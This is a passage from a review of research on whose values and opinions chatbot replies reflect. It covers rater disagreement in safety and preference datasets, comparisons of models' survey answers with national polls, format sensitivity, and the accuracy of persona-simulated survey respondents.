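Judgements of chatbot replies may be noisier still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68 per cent of the repeats. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". If each comparison had only two possible answers, 68 per cent would imply a flip rate of 20 per cent, and correcting for those flips would change an observed 70/30 split between raters to 83/17.

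Two people with identical preferences and that flip rate would agree only 68 per cent of the time. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT agreed about 73 per cent of the time, so noise alone could produce that much disagreement. But the tasks differed, and 75 comparisons leave a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. The participants could also answer "about the same", which the formula ignores. Even so, a single round of ratings is weak evidence that people want different things from a chatbot.

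### Who disagrees about safety

Most rating tasks use three to five people per text, too few to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which 123 raters in the United States judged the last reply in each of 350 conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar concerns, and one "yes" was enough to count a reply as unsafe. A companion set covers 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

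After the team dropped 19 raters for poor work, just over 60 per cent of the ratings in the first set were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure". A safety expert also judged each conversation, and the crowd's majority disagreed with the expert on 34 per cent of them. In nearly all of these cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The crowd may have missed real dangers, or the experts may have applied a stricter standard. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

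Error is hard to separate from opinion when screening raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyses both sets and explains how the team looked for unreliable raters. One warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. The team checked each flagged rater by hand, but a careful person with unusual views would also have been flagged.

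One conversation in the data shows a large difference between groups. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Among the 25 White raters, 36 per cent called the reply unsafe, compared with 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters. About 11 per cent of the variance lies between these two groups and the rest within them, using the same split as for countries. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate a substantial gap, so the between-group share is probably smaller for most other conversations.

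A group difference of this size can still decide the majority label. If a pool had equal numbers of Black and White raters who answered at these rates, 53 per cent would call the reply unsafe. If it were four-fifths White, only 43 per cent would. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting typically imposes a Western, White and male perspective in this way. The arithmetic supports the mechanism, but most of the people outvoted in the second pool would themselves be White (29 of the 43 in every 100 raters).

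Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found that demographic traits affected ratings especially in combination. For example, race and gender together had strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Some groups were very small; only ten raters were Indigenous.

### How much demographics explain

Other studies disagree about whether knowing a rater's background helps predict their answers. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) suggest that the reason is partly statistical. In one dataset, 262 people each rated how offensive roughly 50 Reddit comments were, giving about 13,000 ratings in total. If one older rater is harsh about everything, a simple analysis counts this as 50 pieces of evidence that older people are harsh. Maurer and colleagues instead gave each rater and each comment its own baseline.

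With these baselines included, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, either in that dataset or in a second one on hate speech. An earlier analysis of the Reddit ratings, without baselines for raters, had found such effects. Some combinations of rater and text still mattered. For instance, the number of hateful words in a comment influenced older raters more than younger ones. The researchers also report that raters' attitudes, such as whether they consider hate speech a problem, strongly influenced ratings across the four datasets they examined. Their method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so weak group differences could still exist.

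*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that differences between tweets account for 92 per cent of the variance in labels of sexism, leaving 8 per cent for demographics and everything else. Demographics could still account for a larger share of the disagreement about any one tweet, because the 92 per cent mostly reflects that some tweets are more sexist than others, which raters can agree on.

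Differences between individual raters are not purely random, though. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to predict how each rater would score the toxicity of a comment. Its average error for individual raters was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on pooled labels. If raters differed only by chance, knowing who was rating would not have helped.

Their system then lets a person choose a "jury" whose predicted answers count. Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied, and this changed 14 per cent of the classifications. Having people rate the same items again could not show whether these juries were better, because that depends on whose judgement should count.

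### Preferences among chatbot replies

Safety labels cover only part of what people want from a chatbot. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics but were asked to make some conversations about their values and others about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

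The participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their values, which they rated 54 out of 100 in importance on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's first choice among four models, compared with 25 per cent if the choice were random.

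Some of the variation followed region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. But random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues also found that individual preferences still varied within groups of matching prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

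PRISM is poorly suited to measuring how much disagreement comes from differences between groups and how much from differences between individuals within them. People wrote their own prompts, so usually only one person rated a given set of replies, and a low score could reflect the person, the topic or the reply.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset designed to avoid this problem. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

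A separate survey in the same paper provides the clearest evidence about countries. It covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations, and chose among replies written to express different values on the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle of the map, but substantial numbers fell in each of its four quadrants. A person's country would therefore be a poor guide to the reply they wanted. This matches the pattern in the World Values Survey, although the paper's main results describe the spread within each country and don't calculate how much of the variation is between countries.

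*PLURAL* (2026) is a newer multi-country dataset meant to address PRISM's heavy tilt towards Western countries. It has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has more, about 54,000 for India and 33,000 for Brazil, even counting only prompts that participants wrote themselves.

### Who rates, and what they can choose

Most of these raters do paid tasks online. PRISM recruited English speakers through the research platform Prolific, and its sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. Community Alignment hired its raters through a data-labelling platform, and only 2,215 of the 3,603 belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Balancing those traits does not make paid online workers typical in other respects, such as their attitudes to technology. If disagreement lies mostly within demographic groups, the ratings also depend on which members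 of each group sign up.

Raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every reply is secular, both groups will pick a secular reply, and their choices will look like agreement.

Zhang and colleagues drew four replies at a time from each of 21 models in the usual way. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values. They then tried training models to favour particular values, using PRISM's original replies and an AI judge that chose the reply that best fitted each value. The fine-tuned models did little better than chance against the original models, because the replies differed too little for the judge's choices to provide much information.

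Asking one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60 per cent. Fine-tuned models then won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Community Alignment uses this technique for its candidate replies. In the test, about 40 per cent of sets still had no traditional reply, so a rater who wanted one would have had to pick the least unsuitable answer.

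## Comparing a model's answers with national opinion surveys

Pollsters choose respondents at random, so opinion surveys avoid one weakness of paid ratings, which depend on who signs up. Surveys also use multiple-choice questions, so researchers can ask a language model the same questions and compare its answers with the respondents'.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares the survey answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 American Trends Panel polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships.

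The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each lettered option. One question asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. When told to answer as a Democrat, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave "a great deal" a probability of about 55% and "a fair amount" about 45% (natural log-probabilities of −0.6 and −0.8), with the other options much less likely. The score for each question was 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the group's.

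All 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the models did. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The base models came closest to people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and on lower incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid.

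Santurkar and colleagues connected this shift to the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT. The contractors had a similar profile, and almost none were over 65. People over 65 were among the groups the models matched worst. But this was also true of the base models, which were trained without contractors' ratings, so the choice of contractors cannot fully explain the mismatch.

The most heavily post-trained model, text-davinci-003, usually gave more than 99 per cent of its probability to one option. It gave that much to approving of Joe Biden, though no real group of Democrats is that unanimous. Comparing only the most popular answers would have made it look like a good match for Democrats. It also agreed more with conservatives on religion, which an average over all topics conceals. Santurkar and colleagues meant their scores for examining models rather than as a target to maximise,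 since a model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices.

### GlobalOpinionQA and its three experiments

Durmus and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Most of the questions are about politics and policy or about particular countries and regions.

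The model tested was an Anthropic assistant trained with both human feedback and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. Most of the feedback came from North Americans and was in English. The principles drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. It was therefore unclear in advance whether the feedback or the principles would influence its answers more.

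The prompt supplied the first words of the assistant's reply, to the effect that if it had to select an option, its answer would be the one that followed. The next piece of text was then almost certain to be a letter. The researchers compared the resulting distribution with each country's using this formula:

S(m, c) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − JS(P_m(q), P_c(q))]

Here P_m(q) is the model's answer distribution on question q, P_c(q) is the country's, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance between them. The sum runs over the n questions that respondents in the country answered.

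On the democracy-or-economy question, the model assigned 1.35 per cent to "a strong economy", which 83.08 per cent of Russians chose. Combining all other answers into one option gives a midpoint of 42.2/57.8 between the two distributions. The model's divergence from this midpoint is 0.694 and Russia's is 0.512. Their average is 0.603, and subtracting its square root, 0.776, from 1 gives a similarity of 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.49 for Turkey, where 48.67 per cent chose "a strong economy", and 0.55 for the USA, where 41.2 per cent did.

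The first experiment measured the model's default answers, which were most similar to those of the USA, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues thought the English training data and English-speaking raters were the likely cause, but they did not test this by training a model on other data. They did vary the amount of human-feedback training and were surprised that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled.

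In the second experiment, the model was asked how someone from each of six countries would answer. On average, its answers became most similar to those of the named country, but on particular questions they could overshoot badly. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model by default assigned 67.3 per cent probability to "depends on the situation" and 0.8 per cent to "morally unacceptable". When it was asked how a Russian would answer, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9 per cent. About 31 per cent of Russians chose that answer, roughly the same as in the USA. Another 42.1 per cent of Russians chose "morally acceptable", to which the model assigned 0.5 per cent. In its written explanation, the model cited conservative family values and Orthodox Christianity.

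Asking the model how someone from a particular country would answer sometimes moved its answers away from that country's survey responses. By default, the model mostly agreed that people are better off in a free market. When asked how a Turkish person would answer, it switched to "mostly disagree", although most Turkish respondents agreed.

For the third experiment, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. Changing the language did not bring the model's answers closer to those given in countries where people speak that language. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians.

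One question was whether governments should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. When the question was put in Turkish, the model's answer favoured free speech, while 57 per cent of Turkish respondents favoured letting the government intervene. When the model was asked in English how a Turk would answer, its answer favoured government intervention. The model could therefore produce the majority Turkish answer, but asking in Turkish was not enough to elicit it.

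### Audits of later models

These results describe a single assistant from 2023. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) examined five OpenAI models, and later versions of the paper extend to GPT-4o, released in May 2024. They used the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to place each model on it alongside 107 countries and territories. They prompted each model to answer as "an average human being" or in one of nine similar roles, such as "world citizen", and averaged the results.

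All five models leaned strongly towards self-expression values. They differed more on the axis from traditional to secular values, with no trend over time. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan. Its average distance from a country fell from 2.42 to 1.57 when the prompt named that country. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose to 2.43.

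Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 144 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and the same score as OpinionQA. They showed each model five examples and asked it to write a percentage for every option, instead of reading off its probabilities. Earlier research had found that models describe a group's opinions more accurately this way. However, this changes what the score measures, because a model that writes "31 per cent, 4 per cent, 30 per cent, 35 per cent" may be estimating how people would split rather than giving its own answer.

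| Model | Closest countries or territories | Farthest | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, Norway, Denmark | Jordan, Libya, Ghana | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | Australia, Iceland, New Zealand | Jordan, Moldova, Tunisia | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, Switzerland, Iceland | Jordan, Libya, Tunisia | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Finland, Andorra, Netherlands | Jordan, Libya, Ghana | Tao and colleagues |
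| DeepSeek-R1 | USA, Chile, Slovakia | Egypt, Myanmar, Libya | Liu, Kaneko and Chu |

The gaps in the second audit are fairly small. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the USA and 0.786 with Egypt. GPT-5 had the highest average across all countries, at 0.862.

A model's answers do not necessarily resemble those of the country where it was made. China was among the six countries whose answers differed most from those of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on 63 demographic profiles from three countries. None did best on its home country, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on China. However, Qwen3-4B was by far the smallest of the three, and all three models were answering as the people described in the profiles rather than giving their default answers.

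#### Language and historical period

Liu, Kaneko and Chu reached a different conclusion about translation from that of Durmus and colleagues. They found that using the local language raised the score in more than 82 per cent of 240 combinations of method, model and country. They tested eight languages in ten countries, using the World Values Survey's own translations of the questions. They also combined the change of language with two other methods: telling the model to answer as a member of the country, and showing it examples of the country's real answers.

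When no country was mentioned, switching from English produced modest gains. Chinese raised the models' average score with China from 0.812 to 0.837, and German raised their average score with Germany from 0.841 to 0.861, although GPT-5's score with Germany fell slightly.

The two teams disagree partly because they counted different things as success. Durmus and colleagues emphasised that the model's answers in Russian were still closer to Americans' answers than to Russians'. A country's score can rise without making that country the best match. DeepSeek-R1's score with China rose from 0.817 to 0.850 when the questions were in Chinese, which was still below its score with the USA in English. The newer study also used better translations, newer models and written percentages, so it cannot show which of these changes mattered.

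Other studies also suggest that language has a real but limited effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave simulated respondents a questionnaire in Lithuanian and in English. The average answer to each question shifted by 0.26 points on the rating scale, about five times the variation between repeated runs, but the ranking of the questions by average answer stayed much the same. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked models to judge disputes between countries, and changing the language rarely changed which side they took.

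To study historical periods, Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared models' answers with three waves of the World Values Survey, from 2005 to 2022, on 75 questions common to all three. Answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the newest wave. The test covered only a few countries, whose answers the models already matched about as well as the average human answers did.

*ChronoCulture* (2026) finds a weaker preference for the present. When a prompt gave no date, the newest survey year was the best match for the models' answers more often than any other year, but in every model an earlier year was the best match on more than half of the questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the newest year was the best match only slightly more often than it would have been if all the available years had been equally likely.

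### Do survey questions work on a model?

A single score for a whole country hides disagreement within it. If a question splits a country 50/50, a model that always answers yes and a model that always answers no both get a similarity of 0.44. The score shows that each model is too one-sided, but not which half of the population it agrees with. OpinionQA can show more because it compares a model's answers with those of liberals and conservatives separately.

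Survey designers also wrote their questions for people, which Durmus and colleagues acknowledge limits the surveys' construct validity, meaning how well they measure what researchers intend. One Pew question asks how satisfied respondents are with the way democracy is working "in our country". The model had no country, but it chose "somewhat satisfied" before adding that it was an AI and had no opinion on it.

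Converting the surveys into a dataset also introduced errors. One GlobalOpinionQA question uses a scale from 0 to 10 but lists "very important", the top of the scale, between 1 and 2. A person would probably notice the mistake, but a model's answer might reflect the odd order instead of any view about the question.

#### Option order and evenly split groups

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models to test how much the order of the answer options matters. The questions covered subjects such as sex, health insurance and recent births. All the models tended to favour whichever option was labelled A, especially the small ones. Swapping the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population.

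The researchers then presented the options in many different orders and averaged the results, which cancels out any tendency to pick a particular letter. The base models' answers became almost perfectly even across the options, whatever the question. Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions, but were still closer to an even split than to the American population's answers. GPT-4 did best, but its answers were closer to the population's than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

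An even split might be a reasonable response to questions about sex or health insurance, since a model has neither. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the opinion surveys used in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, where models looked most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly split.

A program that answered the democracy-or-economy question by coin toss would have a similarity of 0.99 with Turkey, 0.92 with the USA and 0.70 with Russia. Its similarity with Turkey would be that high only because Turks were almost equally divided on the question.

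This is another explanation for some OpinionQA results. Base models appeared to resemble people on lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the groups whose answers were most evenly split within their categories. Models appeared to represent people over 65 and widowed people worst, and those groups gave the least evenly split answers.

The explanation fits the assistant in GlobalOpinionQA less well, because its answers were often extremely one-sided. If a model puts all its probability on one of two options, chosen at random, its average Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.56 from a country split 50/50 and 0.55 from one split 90/10, so the evenly split country is no closer to the model. The assistant was not among the 43 models, so nobody has directly tested how much its ranking of countries depends on how evenly their answers are split.

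#### Small changes in format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

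Their procedure may overstate the instability because they recorded only the answer that the model gave at its most predictable setting. If a model's probabilities change from 51/49 to 49/51, its recorded answer flips even though the distribution has barely changed. But *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which sampled many answers, also found a large effect of order. Reversing the options shifted a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on the same scale.

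That model favoured later options, unlike the models that favoured the letter A. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) also finds that the direction of order effects varies by model. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction and need to test each model with the answer options in several orders.

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of forcing a choice. An earlier study had given GPT-4o pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and concluded that it valued lives differently by nationality. When Khan and colleagues offered a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again preferred some countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison among the 11 countries.

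A model's neutral answer is not necessarily its true one, because the model may have learned to choose a safe option whenever it can, as some survey respondents do. Forcing a choice shows which side the model picks when it has to, and offering a neutral option shows that it usually wouldn't pick a side. GlobalOpinionQA's prompt forces a choice, so its results show which side a model picks when it has to, except on questions with an option such as "depends on the situation".

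Studies disagree about how much question format matters. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, while Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural alignment effects when models could answer freely.

### Which results hold up

The researchers who use surveys had anticipated some of these objections. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompts and option orders. Durmus and colleagues shuffled the options and report that their main conclusions stayed largely the same. Liu, Kaneko and Chu also shuffled the options and found that country scores before and after shuffling correlated at 0.966 for the least stable model and 0.997 for GPT-5.

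These checks are compatible with the instability that Khan and colleagues found. Changing the order can alter many individual answers, but if the answers shift in different directions on different questions, the shifts partly cancel in an average over hundreds of questions. The ranking of countries can therefore remain stable even when the answer to any one question is unreliable. A figure such as 1.35 per cent for "a strong economy" illustrates how one-sided an answer can be, but it is weak evidence about the model's view of democracy.

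A ranking that stays the same when the options are shuffled could still be meaningless, because the coin-tossing program would also rank Turkey above the USA and Russia after every shuffle. A better defence of the ranking has to rule out the possibility that some countries are easier to resemble than others.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared each country's answers with both the model's answers and the average of human answers across countries. A country near the human average should score well with almost any moderate model. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the USA as the human average was. It was closer than the human average to some other rich countries, but farther from most countries, especially poorer ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. DeepSeek-R1 had seemed close to Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the human average was even closer to them.

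The map used by Tao and colleagues provides separate support. It compares average positions and ignores how evenly each country's answers are split, so the evenness problem cannot produce its results in the same way. However, the map uses only ten questions, and a model can have the same position as Finland even if its answers vary far less than those of Finns.

Three teams using different questions, measures and ways of obtaining answers found a similar broad pattern. When no country is named, the answers of the assistants they tested were closer to those of rich Western countries than to those of much of the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. The nearest country is much less certain, since it was the USA, Finland or Sweden, depending on the model and method. The cause is also unsettled. English training text is a plausible explanation, but none of the three studies varied it while keeping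 everything else the same.

The claim that translation does not help has held up less well. In newer models it usually helps a little, though not enough to make up for the difference between countries. On average, naming a country does move answers towards that country's answers, but individual results can be far from this average, as the Russian and Finnish examples show.

All these audits are now at least a generation behind the newest assistants, and small choices in how a model is run still affect the answers of more recent models. *Plausible but Not Valid* had six models from 2026 simulate survey respondents at minimal and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. Changing the setting moved average scores by 0.21 standard deviations overall. The shift was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs only for GPT-5.4 and Claude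 Opus 4.7.

It is also uncertain how well multiple-choice answers predict what a model writes in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the letter a model gives the highest probability may not match the answer it then writes out. When Durmus and colleagues asked an assistant about sex between unmarried adults, it put most of its probability on "depends on the situation". Its written reply chose the same option, then added that as an AI system it did not make moral judgements. The survey method counts the answer as an opinion, but a reader might reasonably take the written reply as a refusal to give one.

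## Asking a model to answer as, or for, a member of a group

A model whose default answers resemble those of Finns might still be able to answer as a Jordanian when asked. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed using models this way to stand in for survey respondents. They gave GPT-3, a base model, short first-person descriptions based on real participants in American election surveys and collected its answers for each one. The correlations between these simulated answers resembled those between real people's answers.

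They called the method silicon sampling. It relies on what they call algorithmic fidelity, meaning that the model has already learned how answers vary with who is speaking and needs only a description of the speaker. In their view a language model has many biases rather than one, and the description selects among them. Researchers can then add up the answers:

share of the population giving an answer = sum over all descriptions of (share of people who fit the description × probability that the model gives the answer for that description)

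Asking a model to answer as members of different groups could correct for training text that over-represents some people. Suppose 30 per cent of younger people and 60 per cent of older people oppose lower speed limits, and the two groups are the same size. A model might show 36 per cent opposition by default if younger people wrote four-fifths of its training text. If it answered half the time as a younger person and half the time as an older one, it would give the correct figure of 45 per cent.

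The correction works only if the model's figures for both groups are right. The simulated older people also have to split 60 to 40 instead of all giving the majority answer.

### Moving an answer and moving it closer

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to tell a model about a group. The study put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models for 13 pairs of country and language, such as Jordan and Arabic. For that pair, the first prompt contained only the question in Arabic. The second added "I am from Jordan", which describes the user. The third was a persona prompt, "Answer as if you are from Jordan". The fourth was a forecasting prompt, which asked the model to predict how someone from Jordan would answer.

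They measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default answer in English, and separately whether the move brought it closer to the country's answers:

gain = distance from the default answer to the country − distance from the new answer to the country

Gain and movement can differ widely. Suppose a question has four ordered options, the model's default is the first, and everyone in the country chooses the second. A prompt that shifts the model to the third option moves its answer two-thirds of the way along the scale, but the gain is zero. The table gives the average gain for each prompt, with the average movement in brackets.

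| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona prompt | Forecasting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 (0.137) | 0.007 (0.166) | 0.031 (0.193) | 0.073 (0.261) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 (0.105) | 0.018 (0.150) | 0.019 (0.192) | 0.019 (0.209) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 (0.128) | 0.038 (0.168) | 0.059 (0.216) | 0.075 (0.238) |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 (0.128) | −0.007 (0.169) | 0.020 (0.216) | 0.034 (0.255) |

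The forecasting prompt did best for three of the four models and tied with the persona prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even so, most of the movement did not bring answers closer to the country's. GPT-5.4's forecasts moved 0.261 from its default answers but ended up only 0.073 closer to the country's, which cut the gap by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Changing only the language also moved answers, but slightly further from the country's in three of the four models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu, who had models write percentages, got results more favourable to translation.

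Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable. The 21,008 responses work out to one for each combination of model, prompt, setting and question, and a single answer cannot match the spread of opinion in a divided country. If a country splits 60/40, the best single answer is still 0.40 away. On questions with ordered options, the closest single answer is the country's median. A model therefore scores best by giving the middle of a country's opinion, and the test does not measure whether it can predict how much people there disagree.

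The gains from forecasting were largest on religion and in countries whose answers were far from the models' defaults. Jordan had the largest gain in three of the four models. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen3-235B's forecasts were worse than its defaults. About a quarter of Qwen's answers for those three countries improved, and about 40 per cent got worse.

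Trust in institutions was harder to predict than religion. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than Indians report and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, well-known contrasts between countries better than fine ones. Durmus and colleagues also used a forecasting prompt, and their model greatly overestimated Russian disapproval of sex outside marriage, so forecasting can produce a caricature even though it is the better of the two methods.

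### Generating answers and estimating percentages

Predicting one person's answer is different from estimating how a whole group divides. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emulation, in which a model writes many individual answers and the researchers count them, from estimation, in which the model writes the percentages directly.

They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economics from a 2019 American Trends Panel survey. The target was either the whole survey sample or one of six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants or people with high incomes. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question without seeing the options. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat", while the post-trained models were told to answer as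 a person with that attribute. Another model then matched each answer to one of the survey's four options, and agreed with a human annotator on 74 per cent of a sample of the answers.

The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
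| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were better at emulation in every comparison. Post-trained models were better at estimation in the two larger pairs and nearly tied with the base model in the smallest. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest error of all, 0.142.

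An even split across the four options would have scored 0.271, so by this measure the base models' emulation was hardly better than having no information. The base models did better on Wasserstein distance, beating the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons, because their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options. The post-trained models' emulation was much worse than an even split. Their answers repeated one another, sharing 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as the base models' answers, even though the researchers had raised the randomness setting to encourage variety.

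Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between each pair of groups in the models' answers and compared it with the real distance. Base models shrank the differences to between 66 and 70 per cent of their real size, and post-trained models roughly doubled them. For example, if 70 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans supported a policy, the real distance would be 0.30. A base model would show about 0.20 and a post-trained model about 0.60.

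This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether simulated respondents work. Several studies with encouraging results, including the original work with GPT-3, had base models generate answers. Most of those with discouraging results used post-trained models, which gave nearly the same answers whoever they were supposed to be. Other researchers asked post-trained models for percentages and got fairly good results. These findings are compatible, because a model can estimate roughly how a group divides and still fail to reproduce that division when it answers as one member at a time.

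The explanation is still tentative. The study covers three pairs of fairly small models and one survey on a subject that divides Americans by party, and companies do not release the base versions of their strongest models. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a model to play one character, the helpful assistant, who then has to imitate everyone else. A simpler possibility is that post-training makes all of a model's writing less varied.

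### Too uniform within groups, too different between them

A model that flattens the variation within groups can also exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose 70 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans agree with a statement, and a model gives every simulated member their group's majority answer. Agreement becomes 100 per cent among simulated Democrats and 0 per cent among simulated Republicans, so a difference of 30 points becomes 100. If the two groups were at 70 and 55 per cent instead, both would become 100 per cent and the real difference would disappear.

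In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured how much of the variation in answers depends on a description of the respondent. They described 14,000 European Social Survey participants to two post-trained models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The information in the descriptions accounted for 19 per cent of the variance in the participants' answers. By the same measure, it accounted for 62 per cent with Gemini and 47 per cent with GPT-5-mini.

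Their figures imply that Gemini's answers had nearly 90 per cent of the total human variance, a spread ratio of about 0.94. But variation among people with the same description was about a third of its real size, while variation between descriptions was more than three times its real size. These errors largely offset each other, so Gemini would look almost right if judged by total variance alone.

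Running the prompts again does not restore the missing disagreement. In a repeat test, the variance between runs in answers to the same description was only 12 per cent of the variance among people that the description leaves unexplained. The models' answers correlated 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the individual people described.

Majority answers would erase some group differences and exaggerate others, and larger comparisons find both errors. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers to persona prompts with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models understated or exaggerated group differences depending on the topic, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models' group-specific answers. The models were less accurate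 for people with less education or lower incomes, people without work, and racial and ethnic minorities.

Aaron Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. According to the report's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults. The doubling that Grief-Albert and colleagues found may therefore be typical of partisan economic questions, but it is not a general rule.

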